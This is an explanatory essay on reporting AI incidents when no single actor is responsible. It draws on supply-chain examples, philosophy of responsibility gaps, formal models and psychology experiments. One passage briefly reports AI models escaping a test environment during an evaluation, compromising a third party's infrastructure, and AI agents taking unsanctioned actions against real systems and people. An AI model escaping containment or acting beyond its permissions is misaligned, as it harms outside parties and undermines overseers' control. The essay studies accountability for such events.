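# Reporting AI failures when no single actor can be held responsible

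## What an AI incident report does and why a missing culprit can stop it

An AI incident report describes harm, or a near miss, in which an AI system played a part. Companies, public bodies, affected people and bystanders can send reports to a regulator, to the company that made the system, or to one of several public databases run by private groups. Aviation has collected similar reports since the 1970s, but the practice is newer for AI. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) still described "AI incident" as an emerging term in 2024. Reporting usually starts from an identified company and product, but AI systems often pass through so many hands that nobody can say at the outset which company or product to name.

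### Terms and an example

An *AI incident* is an event in which an AI system contributes to actual harm. The definition in the OECD's *Name it to tame it* covers injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. An incident can be a series of events, involve more than one AI system, or cause harm indirectly, and the definition does not mention fault. A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but did not. The OECD classifies potential harm separately, as a "hazard", while Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count near misses as incidents. Including near misses gives people more events to learn from. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of the reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm.

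The *developer* is the organisation or person that built an AI model or system, and the *deployer* is the one that puts it to use. The closest term in EU law to "developer" is "provider", which is roughly a developer that puts its own name on the product. A *duty to report* is a legal obligation to tell an authority about an incident, and is separate from blame for the incident.

In an invented case, a company trains a general-purpose model, a vendor adapts it into a tool that screens benefit claims, and 20 towns buy the tool. The company and the vendor are both developers, and the towns are deployers. The model sometimes mistakes a one-off back-payment on a payslip for a regular wage. The vendor's software turns the wage estimate into a warning flag, and every town has set its own system to stop payments when the flag appears. Over a year, each town wrongly stops one household's payments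 in this way. Each benefits office hears the complaint, treats it as an isolated error and doesn't look into it further.

### What a report is for

If one town did report its error, the other 19 would have a warning and could check their own files. An authority could investigate and ask for the logs before anybody overwrote them. The vendor could learn that its tool mishandles back-payments. The household would have a record to support its claim for the money, and the public would find out that software was stopping benefits. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) lists similar aims for the EU's rules: early detection, accountability, quick action and public trust.

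Wei and Heim reviewed incident reporting in nine safety-critical American industries and concluded that systems built for both learning and accountability are rare, because the two goals favor opposing design choices. A company that expects a fine for what it reports has a reason not to report.

Warning, learning, redress and accountability also differ in how much they depend on finding a culprit. A warning needs a description of what happened and, ideally, the name of the product. Learning needs causes. Only accountability strictly needs somebody to hold responsible, and redress falls in between. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) sorts the possible responses to harm from AI supply chains into halting the harm, correcting it, compensating for it and preventing it in advance. A town can restart a household's payments and pay the arrears without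 knowing why they stopped. Compensation for an eviction in the meantime is harder, because whoever is asked to pay will want to know why they are responsible. So a reporting system that waits until a culprit is identified delays warning and learning unnecessarily.

### Five questions that people run together

"Who is responsible?" can mean at least five things, and much of the trouble with reporting comes from confusing them. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes causal responsibility, the duties that come with a role, legal liability and moral responsibility, following the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart. For incident reports, it helps to split the role duties into the duty to report and the duty to repair.

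Porter and colleagues suggest a test for who or what contributed causally. Anything, including an AI system, is a cause if it is a necessary part of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. In the benefits case, the misread payslip, the vendor's flag and the town's automatic stop together halted the payments, and the household would have received its money if any one of them had been missing. Each is therefore a cause, and the test does not require anyone to decide which was the most important.

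According to Porter and colleagues, an actor is to blame only if it caused the result, could have done otherwise, was in a position to foresee the result, and fell short of a duty or a general standard of care. The vendor seems to be a candidate for blame because it sold a benefits tool without testing it on back-payments. The model company may never have heard of the tool, so it may not have been in a position to foresee the result.

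Who is legally liable depends on the branch of law. In common-law countries, negligence requires a duty of care, a breach of that duty, and harm that the breach caused and that falls within the duty's scope. Strict product liability can apply to a maker who was not careless. A town might owe the household money under one rule while the vendor, arguably more careless, owes it nothing.

The duty to report depends on an organization's role and can arise before anyone has settled blame or liability. Under *Article 73* of the EU AI Act, for instance, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident once it has established a causal link to the system, or the reasonable likelihood of one, whether or not the provider was at fault. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, describes the Commission as taking the same position on the most capable general-purpose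 models, so a company that reports a serious incident does not admit wrongdoing by doing so.

Often, whoever can fix the problem must fix it. The vendor could change its flagging rule in an afternoon, even if the misreading began in a model it did not build and cannot alter. The town can switch off the automatic stop, whether or not it was careless to switch it on.

Confusing cause with blame has practical effects. Porter and colleagues mention an NHS England document that advises people investigating patient-safety incidents not to use the word "cause", because staff associate it so strongly with blame and liability. They instead insist that causing a harm is necessary but not sufficient for being blamed or sued. This is logically correct, but it may not reassure a benefits officer who is filling in a form.

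### Five ways for the culprit to be missing

Sometimes the actor is unknown. Suppose a stranger had fed forged employment records into one town's data, and no log showed who did it or which tool produced the forgeries. *Attribution* means finding out which actors or systems contributed and how. Hopkins and colleagues describe a technical reason why it is hard here. Different inputs, and different models, can produce the same output, so an output doesn't identify a single source. One system's outputs also often become another's inputs or training data, which makes the source even harder to trace.

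The benefits case as first told is an example of *diffuse responsibility*, in which everybody involved is known and each contributed a little. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives several reasons why this is common in AI supply chains. Suppliers keep what they know about risks to themselves, probably for commercial reasons. A supplier may be unaware that it has created a risk. Some risks come from how components interact, so they appear only once a user runs the whole system. The model company could test how well its model reads payslips and be satisfied with 99% accuracy, because the test doesn't show what a town will do with the other 1%.

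An organisation can also be at fault when none of its members is. Suppose one town's council voted to drop human review of flagged claims. The councillors relied on an official, who relied on a lawyer's good-faith opinion about an earlier version of the tool. The council as a body was careless, though each person in it behaved reasonably. Philosophers call this a *responsibility void* and dispute whether it occurs. Porter and colleagues take the practical view that an investigator can start by attributing the decision to the institution when it is unclear which individuals decided or failed to act.

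Sometimes an AI system does something that nobody intended. In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, note that OpenAI disclosed the events publicly and also told European AI regulators. The UK AI Security Institute also recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by AI agents against real systems and people across ten evaluation runs, according to Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. Such behaviour raises the worry that there is a *responsibility gap*, meaning that nobody can fairly be held responsible for some of what an autonomous system does. The July incident could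 still be reported, because it was clear whose models had caused it.

Finally, the harm may be visible only when cases from many towns are combined. Suppose ordinary clerical mistakes already stop an average of two households' payments in each town each year, and the tool adds one, making three. If mistakes arrive at random (a Poisson distribution), chance alone produces three or more in about one year out of three, so a sensible manager would not open an inquiry. Across all 20 towns, however, clerical mistakes would account for an expected 40 cases, but there are 60, a total that chance would reach only about twice in a thousand years. No single town has this evidence. Someone who read all 20 towns' files would probably not even need the statistics, because 20 of the 60 households would turn out to have had a back-payment.

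The situations overlap. The benefits case combines diffuse responsibility with *aggregate harm*, which is part of why it is so easy to miss.

### Where an incident can stop

Missing attribution can halt an incident at four points on its way to regulators and the public.

An AI failure can go unnoticed because a wrong decision becomes an AI incident only when somebody suspects the AI, and a benefits officer who finds an error will tend to look for a typing mistake. Automated monitoring only partly solves this. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of incidents in generative AI cloud services in which people, not monitoring software, reported 38.3% of the cases. They add that developers and deployers may be unable to detect incidents with diffuse effects, which leaves detection to the people affected. Those people mostly complain to the organization they dealt with directly. In a European Commission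 poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers who reported a product problem went to the retailer or service provider, 26% to the manufacturer and 10% to a government agency. The households in the example would complain to the town hall, and their complaints would go no further.

Even after somebody has noticed a failure, it may be unclear who must report it. The town assumes that the vendor will, the vendor has not heard about the failure, and the model company does not know that the tool exists. One remedy is to require deployers to notify the companies further up the supply chain, as the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) does. The vendor would then receive twenty notices, and the pattern would be hard to overlook. But the towns have to pass on only *serious* incidents, and under the draft a violation of rights is reportable only if it interferes with them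 significantly and on a large scale. A town that sees one affected household therefore does not have to report it, even though the towns' reports together would show how large the scale is. Schwab and colleagues found no mechanism for combining related incidents that each fall below the threshold, a gap that earlier research had identified in both California's law and the EU's.

Doubt about whether a duty applies also lets companies avoid reporting, and there is some evidence that they do. Wei and Heim describe Kesari's 2023 research on American data-breach laws, some of which exempted encrypted data. Companies in states with this exemption did not report breaches even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. After states closed the loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. An AI vendor might similarly avoid reporting by saying it could not establish that its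 system was involved.

The form is another obstacle. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the Commission's draft template identifies the product by its EU database number, its serial or batch number and its software versions. Unlike a vendor, a household does not have these details, and a town may not know which model its tool runs on. Article 73 eases the problem by letting a provider send an incomplete first report and complete it later. Sidhu and colleagues' own template goes further by letting reporters mark dates and the numbers of people affected as known, estimated or unknown, and tick "unknown" among the suspected contributing factors. But its fields for the model's name and version offer no such option, so a reporter who cannot name the system would still have to improvise.

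A completed report can still have no effect if nobody follows it up. An authority that wants a tool corrected needs someone to order to correct it, and a journalist who can't name a company or official has a weaker story. The pressure to find someone can also cause harm. Porter and colleagues describe how liability and blame tend to fall on the human operator nearest to the harm, partly because that person is the easiest to sue and partly because their failure to step in is the most visible step in the chain of events. In the benefits case, that would be the caseworker who did not override the flag. The town reprimands the caseworker and closes the file, while the same rule keeps stopping payments in the other 19 towns.

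## Theories of harm without a responsible individual

### Many hands

A town that reprimands a caseworker but keeps using the faulty rule has singled out one of many contributors. Because many officials contribute in many ways to a government's decisions, it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the *problem of many hands*. His *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980) rejects two common answers. One holds the person at the top of the hierarchy responsible, though that person may have known nothing. The other spreads responsibility over the whole organisation, so that all the members are equally to blame or none of them is.

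Thompson prefers ordinary personal responsibility, under which people answer for an outcome insofar as they caused it and did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. In a later version of the essay, *The Problem of Many Hands* (2004), Thompson adds that one official can be more responsible than another without owing a proportionately larger share of the compensation.

Much of the argument rebuts excuses. *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) considers the common excuse "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have". This is often true in a large organisation, because one official can easily replace another. But if it excuses the first official, it also excuses every possible replacement, and then nobody is responsible. Thompson therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome had no other sufficient act been present.

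Ignorance is also a weaker excuse than it looks. An oil executive who didn't foresee that a particular crew would skip a particular check can still be responsible, because crews in a hurry are known to skip checks. Whether we can identify someone responsible also depends on how we describe the outcome. Perhaps nobody caused "the environmental harm from the spill", but a few people did cause the failure to take the usual precautions at one well. In the benefits case, it isn't obvious who caused households to lose their income, but the vendor sold the tool without trying it on back-payments, and somebody there probably signed off the test plan.

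Thompson concedes that even after investigators have given every individual a fair share of blame, the harm can still be far larger than all the individual faults put together. Often, though, the problem is that too many people are responsible. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in Nathalie Smuha's handbook on AI, gives the example of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, somebody else had not checked them, and the designers had fitted no warning lights. Several people were clearly responsible, but it was uncertain how much responsibility each of them bore.

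The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to software in the 1990s. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas, lists the four barriers to accountability that she identified: many hands, bugs, the computer as scapegoat, and ownership without liability. Programmers treat bugs as a fact of life, so a fault that somebody could have caught begins to seem unavoidable. Blaming the computer ends an inquiry before it reaches a person. Software companies own their products but use licence terms to disclaim responsibility for what they do. One of Nissenbaum's cases was the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that killed and injured patients in the 1980s. According to Ethics Unwrapped, the US Food and Drug Administration restructured its reporting requirements for radiation equipment after those accidents.

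Nissenbaum thought that accountability could be restored, and Tigard (2021), in *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, cites an explicit standard of care and strict liability for producers as two of the proposed remedies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* also lists Nissenbaum among the writers who stress answerability, the obligation to explain oneself, which is the sense of accountability closest to an incident report. A vendor can explain how its tool misread a payslip well before anyone knows whether the vendor was careless.

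### A decision that no official supported

Voting procedures give the best reason to doubt Thompson's assumption that a patient investigator will usually find some responsible individuals. Suppose three town officials decide whether to buy the benefits tool. The town's rules allow approval only if testing, data and human oversight are all adequate, and the officials vote on each condition separately.

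| | Testing adequate? | Data adequate? | Oversight adequate? | Would approve the tool? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official A | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Official B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Official C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Panel | Yes (2–1) | Yes (2–1) | Yes (2–1) | Yes, under the rules |

Each condition passes by two votes to one, so the panel approves the tool. Yet each official thinks one condition fails, so all three would have rejected the tool in a direct vote. Philosophers call this pattern the discursive dilemma.

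Christian List and Philip Pettit use such cases to argue that some organisations are *group agents*, which form judgements and act on them as a unit. The panel's judgement here is the opposite of every member's, so nobody could work it out by asking the members what they think of the tool. Collins and de Haan (2023) explain in *Group Responsibility and Historicism* that List and Pettit hold the group responsible for a bad decision that its procedure produced and that no member would have made alone. The paper also reports wide agreement among philosophers that a group's responsibility neither implies nor rules out that of its members. Blaming the panel therefore leaves open whether Official A is also responsible.

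One reason to want a responsible group is the remainder that Thompson's method leaves over. Storrs-Fox, in *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, discusses the British scandal in which the National Health Service gave contaminated blood products to thousands of patients. Each person's culpability may have been quite small, given the size of their contribution, the pressures on them and how much they understood. On this view only the group, the British state, is fully culpable for harm on that scale. (Whether ordinary people judge groups this way is a matter for experiments.)

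AI may weaken the argument. Storrs-Fox thinks that an agent is culpable only if it can understand moral matters and apply that understanding to the action in question. People don't consider a dog guilty of dirtying the carpet, and current AI systems arguably resemble the dog in this respect. An organisation understands moral matters through its human members, so a group with AI members is culpable for an action only if humans played a suitable part in bringing it about. On this account, a council whose software stops payments without human review might be less culpable than one whose staff stop them, which would perversely reward councils for removing people. However, the council can still be held responsible for its earlier decision to install the software, because humans made that decision.

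Group agency also doesn't cover a whole supply chain. Collins and de Haan deal with organised groups and set looser ones aside as much more contentious. The council and the vendor each have a procedure for reaching decisions, but the model company, the vendor and the 20 towns share none. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) propose a behavioural test that counts a set of agents as one agent when treating their joint actions as rational and goal-directed predicts what they do. The benefits chain would probably fail this test, because its members want different things and no shared goal explains why a payslip error in one company's model became a missed rent payment.

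#### Is anybody on the panel responsible?

The meaning of "could have done otherwise" determines whether the panel's approval is a responsibility void, an outcome for which no individual is responsible. On one reading, a member could have done otherwise only if they had an option that would have blocked the tool whatever the others did. If the three vote at the same time, the approval is a void on this reading, because any two members can outvote the third on every condition, so nobody has such an option.

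The philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees used a weaker reading, which Jiang and Naumov (2025) describe in *Higher-Order Responsibility*. On this reading, it is enough that a person did not use the most effective way they had to prevent the outcome. For each official, that was to vote no on all three conditions. None of them did, so all three are responsible and there is no longer a void. However, this definition also puts Official A at fault for voting honestly on data and oversight.

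It also splits responsibility. A helped to pass data and oversight, B testing and oversight, and C testing and data, so they are responsible for different parts of the decision. Braham and van Hees call this *fragmentation*. They proved that in settings like this one, a procedure with neither voids nor fragmentation must be a dictatorship, in which one person determines the result. If a town let a single officer approve software, it would always know whom to ask, but it would lose whatever the other two officials might have noticed.

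An individualist has a simpler reply, which is that the officials are responsible for the procedure they accepted. Any of them could have asked for a final vote on the tool as a whole, and the minutes would have shown three objectors to a tool the panel had just approved. Thompson's 2017 essay supports this reply because it includes an organisation's continuing practices and structures among the outcomes officials can be responsible for.

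The reply is convincing for a small panel that can change its own rules, but less so where a ministry wrote the rules 15 years ago. Thompson admits that a search for the designers of a bad procedure runs into the problem of many hands again. Some have left, some knew of the defect but lacked the power to fix it, and others had the power but did not know. Voids in the strict sense may therefore be rare, but the person the individualist would hold responsible can be as hard to find as any other.

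### Machines that learn

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a *responsibility gap*. Traditionally the maker or operator of a machine is responsible for what it does, because they can know how it will behave and control it. But a machine that keeps learning after its release changes its own behaviour. According to Matthias, its makers and operators then cannot predict what it will do, even in principle, so it is unfair to hold them responsible, and it makes no sense to blame the machine either.

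Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci later divided the gap into four. *The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) lists these as gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. In the benefits case, a culpability gap would mean that nobody deserves blame for the stopped payments. A moral accountability gap would mean that the caseworker can't explain to a household why its money stopped, and a public accountability gap that the council can't explain it to auditors or voters. A gap in active responsibility opens earlier, when engineers and managers don't see preventing such errors as their job. Blame is central only to the culpability gap. A good incident report supplies explanations, and a duty to write one gives someone a specific responsibility, so reporting can narrow the other three gaps while the dispute over culpability continues.

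#### The case against a gap

Sceptics argue that people who knowingly take a risk are responsible for the resulting harm, even if they had no control when it happened. The chapter in Smuha's handbook gives the example of a driver who knows that they have epilepsy, has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. The driver had no control during the seizure, but they are responsible because they knew the risk, weighed it and chose to drive. In the same way, a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon cannot predict which civilian it might kill, but knows that it might kill civilians and is therefore responsible if it does.

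The chapter allows that there may be a gap if nobody could or should have foreseen the consequences. The dispute is therefore about how precisely a person must have foreseen the harm. Anyone who bought the benefits tool could foresee that it would sometimes stop a payment wrongly, but perhaps nobody foresaw that it would treat a back-payment as a wage. If it is enough to foresee the general kind of error, very few harms fall into a gap, but a great many do if a person must, legally or morally, have foreseen the specific one. Thompson's standard, under which executives should expect the *kind* of mistake that happened, favours the broader description. This seems right for a company selling to benefits offices, though a description can be too broad. It is also foreseeable that software sometimes harms people, and that cannot make every programmer responsible for every harm.

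In 2022, Peter Königs also challenged people who believe in responsibility gaps to say more exactly when the gaps arise and to explain why they would be bad. Often the main concern is that the harm will happen again, and preventing that may not require a culprit. The Smuha chapter illustrates this with an algorithm that ignores women's job applications. A programmer who fixes it prevents further harm, whether or not anyone deserves punishment for what already happened. This argument is persuasive when someone has both the skill and a reason to make the repair, but a vendor that expects no consequences may lack the reason.

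Tigard objects that people hold others responsible in several ways, and only some of these need a wrongdoer who can feel guilt. Societies fine corporations, for example, though corporations feel nothing. People could similarly correct or sanction an AI system, although Tigard concedes that this falls short of full human responsibility and that sanctions would be less likely to work on a system more intelligent than people. Correcting the system would be worthwhile for a household whose payments have stopped, but it wouldn't provide an apology or money.

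The Smuha chapter also argues, more importantly for reporting, that a responsibility gap would not change the duties that come with a role, and that a system's unpredictability is a reason for its developers to think harder about what might go wrong. Even if Matthias's conclusion were correct, it would not excuse a company from reporting.

#### The nearest human

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named the habit of blaming the nearest operator when a technical system fails. Elish compared the operator to a car's crumple zone, which buckles in a crash to protect the driver. An operator who becomes a *moral crumple zone* takes the blame for a system they had limited control over, which protects the system's reputation. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators took much of the blame although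 a misleading indicator light had suggested that a stuck valve was closed. Another is Air France flight 447, whose pilots lost control in 2009 after the autopilot disengaged without warning. The safety driver in Uber's fatal 2018 test-car crash may be a more recent example.

Elish's account is compatible with Matthias's. Nobody may deserve the blame for a harm, as Matthias argues, and a scapegoat may still receive it, as Elish describes. In incident reports, the danger is treating "operator error" as a complete explanation. A report that names the caseworker who failed to override a flag should also include how many flags that caseworker saw in a day and how long they had for each.

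### Gaps and diffusion in formal models

Logicians have tried to define these situations precisely enough to prove things about them. In *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) consider agents who each act once, in a fixed order, knowing what everyone before them did. A formula specifies which combinations of actions are unacceptable. An agent is *counterfactually responsible* for an unacceptable combination if, on their turn, they had an action that would have prevented it whatever the later agents did. The procedure has a *gap* if an unacceptable combination can occur with no agent responsible, and *diffusion* if one can occur with two or more agents responsible.

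Two versions of one example show how these arise. Factories A and B share a river. If the fish die only when both factories dump their waste, either factory could have saved them by not dumping, so both are responsible when the fish die. Responsibility is then diffused, and each factory can blame the other. If instead one factory's waste is enough to kill the fish, and A decides before B, A cannot guarantee that the fish live, because B might dump anyway. Once A has dumped, B can't save them either, so nobody is responsible.

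The benefits chain resembles the river example in which both factories must dump to cause harm. The misread payslip, the flag and the automatic stop were all necessary, so if the model company, the vendor and the town could each have prevented their part, all three are counterfactually responsible. The test for blame in Porter and colleagues seemed to excuse the model company, but the formal definition includes it because it doesn't require knowing that harm would follow.

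Responsibility changes if the panel of officials vote in turn and see the earlier ballots. After A has marked testing as inadequate, B can block the tool by doing the same, and if B doesn't, C can. B and C are therefore both responsible for the approval, while A, who voted first, could not have guaranteed any outcome. Voting in turn removes the responsibility void but creates diffusion, because more than one person is now responsible. The definition doesn't consider that B and C would have had to vote against their own beliefs about testing to block the tool.

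Jiang and Naumov mainly show how hard it is to check a procedure for these defects. Thirty agents who each choose yes or no can produce more than a billion combinations. Checking for diffusion is complete for the problem class Π₂, whose questions have the form "for every such choice, is there a choice such that …?" Checking for gaps is complete for Π₃, which adds another "for every". Computer scientists believe no efficient general method exists for either class. Yet checking that a procedure is free of both defects is only as hard as checking for diffusion.

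Most organisations won't notice these worst cases. The panel casts nine ballots, so there are only 512 combinations, which a laptop can check in an instant. The model's assumptions are the larger obstacle. It lets each agent act only once, although vendors update their tools and towns change their settings many times. It also assumes that everyone sees what came before, although suppliers keep what they know about risks to themselves. "Guarantee" is also a strong word for software, because more testing would have made the vendor's error less likely but could not have ruled out every error.

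#### Responsible for the gap

Jiang and Naumov's *Higher-Order Responsibility* offers a way to close responsibility gaps. When nobody is responsible for a bad result, somebody may still be responsible for that gap. In the river example where one factory's waste is enough to kill the fish and A goes first, A could have refrained from dumping. B's choice would then have decided whether the fish died, and B would have been responsible for any deaths. By dumping, A created the gap, so A has *second-order* responsibility. The paper also gives the example of a conference submission that goes unreviewed. If the assigned reviewer fails to review it, the reviewer is responsible. If the chair never assigned a reviewer, the chair is responsible. If the chair falls ill and nobody appoints a replacement, there is a gap at the second level as well.

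Jiang and Naumov prove that with *n* agents who each act once in order, the gap is always empty by level *n*. With three factories, for each dead fish, some factory is responsible at the first, second or third level. Checking whether level *d* is enough to empty the gap is Π₂d₊₁-complete, so each level adds two alternations of "for every" and "there is".

The theorem is less surprising than it sounds, because the definition partly created the gap. If A alone dumps its waste and the fish die, most people would blame A. Under the definition, A is not responsible because B might have dumped too, which is close to the excuse Thompson rejected, that someone else would have done it. Higher levels restore the responsibility that the first level excluded. But they require a complete list of the agents and of what each could have done, so they don't help when the person who fed forged records into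 a system is unknown. Organisations can learn from the example of the chair. If it is nobody's job to watch for a kind of failure, whoever should have given somebody that job bears some responsibility.

### The Accountability Horizon

Tibebu and Shemtaga make the bolder claim that once AI agents are autonomous enough and work in a loop with people, no way of dividing responsibility among individuals can be both fair and complete. If this were true, rules meant to identify one responsible party would sometimes have an impossible goal.

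The model is a network of humans and AI agents who influence one another. An AI agent's *executive autonomy* is the share of its actions that fall outside what its human supervisor would approve. Its *epistemic autonomy* measures how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. Its *compound autonomy* is the product of the two, so an agent scoring 0.9 on both has a compound autonomy of 0.81. The theorem concerns loops that contain at least one human and one AI agent, such as a doctor who corrects a diagnostic model that then adapts to the corrections.

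The authors set four conditions for a legitimate division of responsibility:

- an agent has a share only if it had some causal effect on the outcome;
- no agent's share exceeds the probability with which it could foresee the outcome;
- at least one agent has more than a trivial share;
- the shares add up to 1.

The proof uses a lemma that limits the probability with which any member can foresee the loop's outcomes. In a loop of three members where the less autonomous AI agent scores 0.8, that probability is at most 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. Each member's share of responsibility is then at most 0.2 and the total at most 0.6, so at least 40% of the responsibility has no owner. For a smallest loop with *n* members, the shares cannot add up to 1 once the lowest compound autonomy exceeds 1 − 1/*n*. This threshold, 0.5 for two members and about 0.67 for three, is the Accountability Horizon. The proof also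 assumes that the loop settles into a single stable state, that an AI agent's behaviour is a mixture of a human-aligned part and an autonomous part, and that having a causal effect goes together with having some foresight.

As first described, none of the three worked examples crosses the threshold. A hospital system scores 0.175 against a threshold of 0.667, a trading system scores 0.621, and a system that drafts policy for officials has no loop. Raising the trading agents' autonomy to 0.7 leaves 10% of the responsibility unassigned. The paper also reports simulations of 3,000 systems, but acknowledges that they test the model's consistency and not its fit to real organisations.

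#### Problems with the proof

The lemma is the weak point, because people can know how often an AI system goes wrong even if its workings are completely hidden. A caseworker who has learned that half of all flags are mistaken knows that any given flag has a 50% chance of being mistaken. A related bound in the paper's appendix includes such a base rate, but the lemma leaves it out and so puts the caseworker's foresight at zero when the system is fully autonomous. With the base rate restored, three members of a loop could each take a third of the responsibility for a harm that happens half the time, at any level of autonomy, so the theorem as stated does not follow.

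Rare harms cause the opposite problem. Suppose a technician working alone, with no AI involved, knowingly skips a check, which creates a 1% risk of an accident, and the accident happens. Under the foreseeability condition, the technician can bear at most 1% of the responsibility, leaving nobody to bear the other 99%. The result is an "impossibility" in a case where almost everyone would blame the technician. Tibebu and Shemtaga's proof that a legitimate division always exists *below* the horizon avoids this only by requiring that the members' chances of foreseeing the outcome add up to at least 1. The foreseeability condition treats the chance of a harm and a person's share of the blame for it as the same quantity, although they are different.

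The model also fits real organisations badly. Its only agents are individual humans and AI systems, so it leaves out companies and councils, which carry most legal duties. AI agents can hold shares of responsibility, so a "legitimate" division might give most of it to software that can neither pay compensation nor explain its actions. The proof also requires that nobody outside the loop can affect the outcome. In most workplaces, a manager can switch the tool off and would be an obvious person to ask about a failure.

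The theorem does show a real tension, which doesn't depend on a threshold. If each person is responsible only for what they could foresee, and responsibility for every harm must be fully assigned, some harms can't meet both requirements. Tibebu and Shemtaga point out that the law already handles this through joint and several liability, under which each defendant can owe the whole of an indivisible harm. They also note that the impossibility disappears if responsibility may rest on the collective. An incident report can be filed before either solution is applied, because it doesn't divide responsibility into shares.

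### Assigning the duty to report in advance

Thompson's own solution is to assign responsibility before the next failure. An inquiry looks at a past failure mainly to learn which parts of the organisation need changing, and then names particular people to oversee those parts. If the overseers neglect the task, it is clear whom to blame, even if many hands caused the next disaster. Thompson notes the irony that this creates more hands, though with more precisely defined jobs.

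A duty to report suits this treatment because it concerns one simple act. Jiang and Naumov's definitions can even help with the drafting. Let the unacceptable result be that no report reaches the authority:

- If the rule says that the town *or* the vendor must report, either could have prevented the silence. Both are responsible, and each may wait for the other.
- If a report counts only when the town supplies the facts *and* the vendor then files them, a silent town leaves a gap. The vendor had nothing to file, and the town could not have guaranteed that the vendor would file it.
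- If the town has its own duty to pass on the facts, and the vendor has a separate duty to file what it receives, each omission has exactly one owner.

The last arrangement doesn't require anyone to decide who caused the payments to stop. It would work equally well if there were a responsibility gap, if the panel's approval were a void, or if a stranger had forged the records. An investigator can also easily check whether the notice went out on time.

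Such a rule must still assign the duty to the right person. Thompson wants overseers to be independent and knowledgeable, but admits that the two conflict, since the people who know most about an organisation tend to have friends in it. A vendor's engineers will recognise a back-payment error sooner than an outsider would, but they have more reason to keep quiet about it. The rule could also create a new crumple zone. If the duty falls on a junior compliance officer who cannot see the logs or overrule the sales department, that officer will take the blame for everybody else's silence. The organisation should hold the duty and assign it to a post with the access and authority to carry it out.

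A report that assigns no blame should still record who did what. The commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 chose not to blame individuals, and Thompson, in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014), thinks its recommendations suffered as a result. Its report described a "failure of imagination" and information that "was not shared", which gave reformers little idea of whose job to change. Thompson argues that investigators need to know who made which decisions, and what alternatives they had, even if nobody will be punished. For the benefits tool, that means recording that the council's panel approved it in three votes, that the vendor's test plan contained no back-payments, and that a named post had the power to turn off the automatic stop.

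## Experiments on how people judge groups and organisations

Philosophers disagree about whether a council can be guilty when none of its members is, but most people get angry without considering that question. Their anger may matter for reporting, because it could affect whether a household complains or a journalist pursues the story. Psychologists have tested how people react when a wrongdoer acts as part of a group, is an organisation, or is unnamed.

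The experiments are only indirectly relevant to reporting. Most use short stories or small games, and none measures whether anybody reports or investigates an incident. They also give participants facts that an investigator might need months to establish, such as who did what and whether it caused the harm. In real cases, people complain well before those facts are established.

### Less punishment for each member

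In *Diffusion of punishment in collective norm violations*, Keshmirian, Hemmatian and colleagues (2022) tested whether people punish somebody less for doing harm in a group than for doing it alone. In Experiment 1, 1,002 Americans each read four stories and rated how much punishment one named character deserved, from 1 to 7. In one story, Stacey realises that the clamp on a new rock-climbing harness is faulty, but she straps Kate in anyway and asks her to go first. Kate falls to her death. Some participants read this version, and others read one in which Stacey acts with Anita and James.

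The stories also varied whether the characters meant to do harm and whether anybody died. This gave four kinds of case, with different results:

| | Nobody dies | Somebody dies |
|---|---|---|
| No intent to harm | Neutral act: *more* punishment for a group member | Accident: less punishment for a group member |
| Intent to harm | Failed attempt: no difference | Intentional killing: less punishment for a group member |

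By the paper's estimates, the odds of a harsher rating were about 1.8 times as high for a lone killer as for one who killed in a group. For accidental deaths, the odds were about 1.5 times as high. For failed attempts, a Bayesian analysis favoured no difference between acting alone and acting in a group by about 20 to 1.

Participants were more lenient towards group members only where several people had caused a death. There are two obvious reasons to go easier on a group member. Stacey's friends may have swept her along, so that the intention was less her own, or she may have contributed less to the death because Anita and James contributed too. Failed attempts help to separate these explanations, because a would-be killer who fails has the intention but has caused no death. If participants had thought that being in a group weakened the intention, they should have been lenient here as well,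 and they weren't. Group members did receive less punishment for accidents, where there was no bad intention to weaken.

Psychologists use the term *discounting* for the tendency to give one cause less weight after learning about others. Keshmirian and colleagues call the resulting leniency *diffusion of punishment*. They contrast it with the law in many American states, where everyone who takes part in a felony that kills somebody counts as having caused the death.

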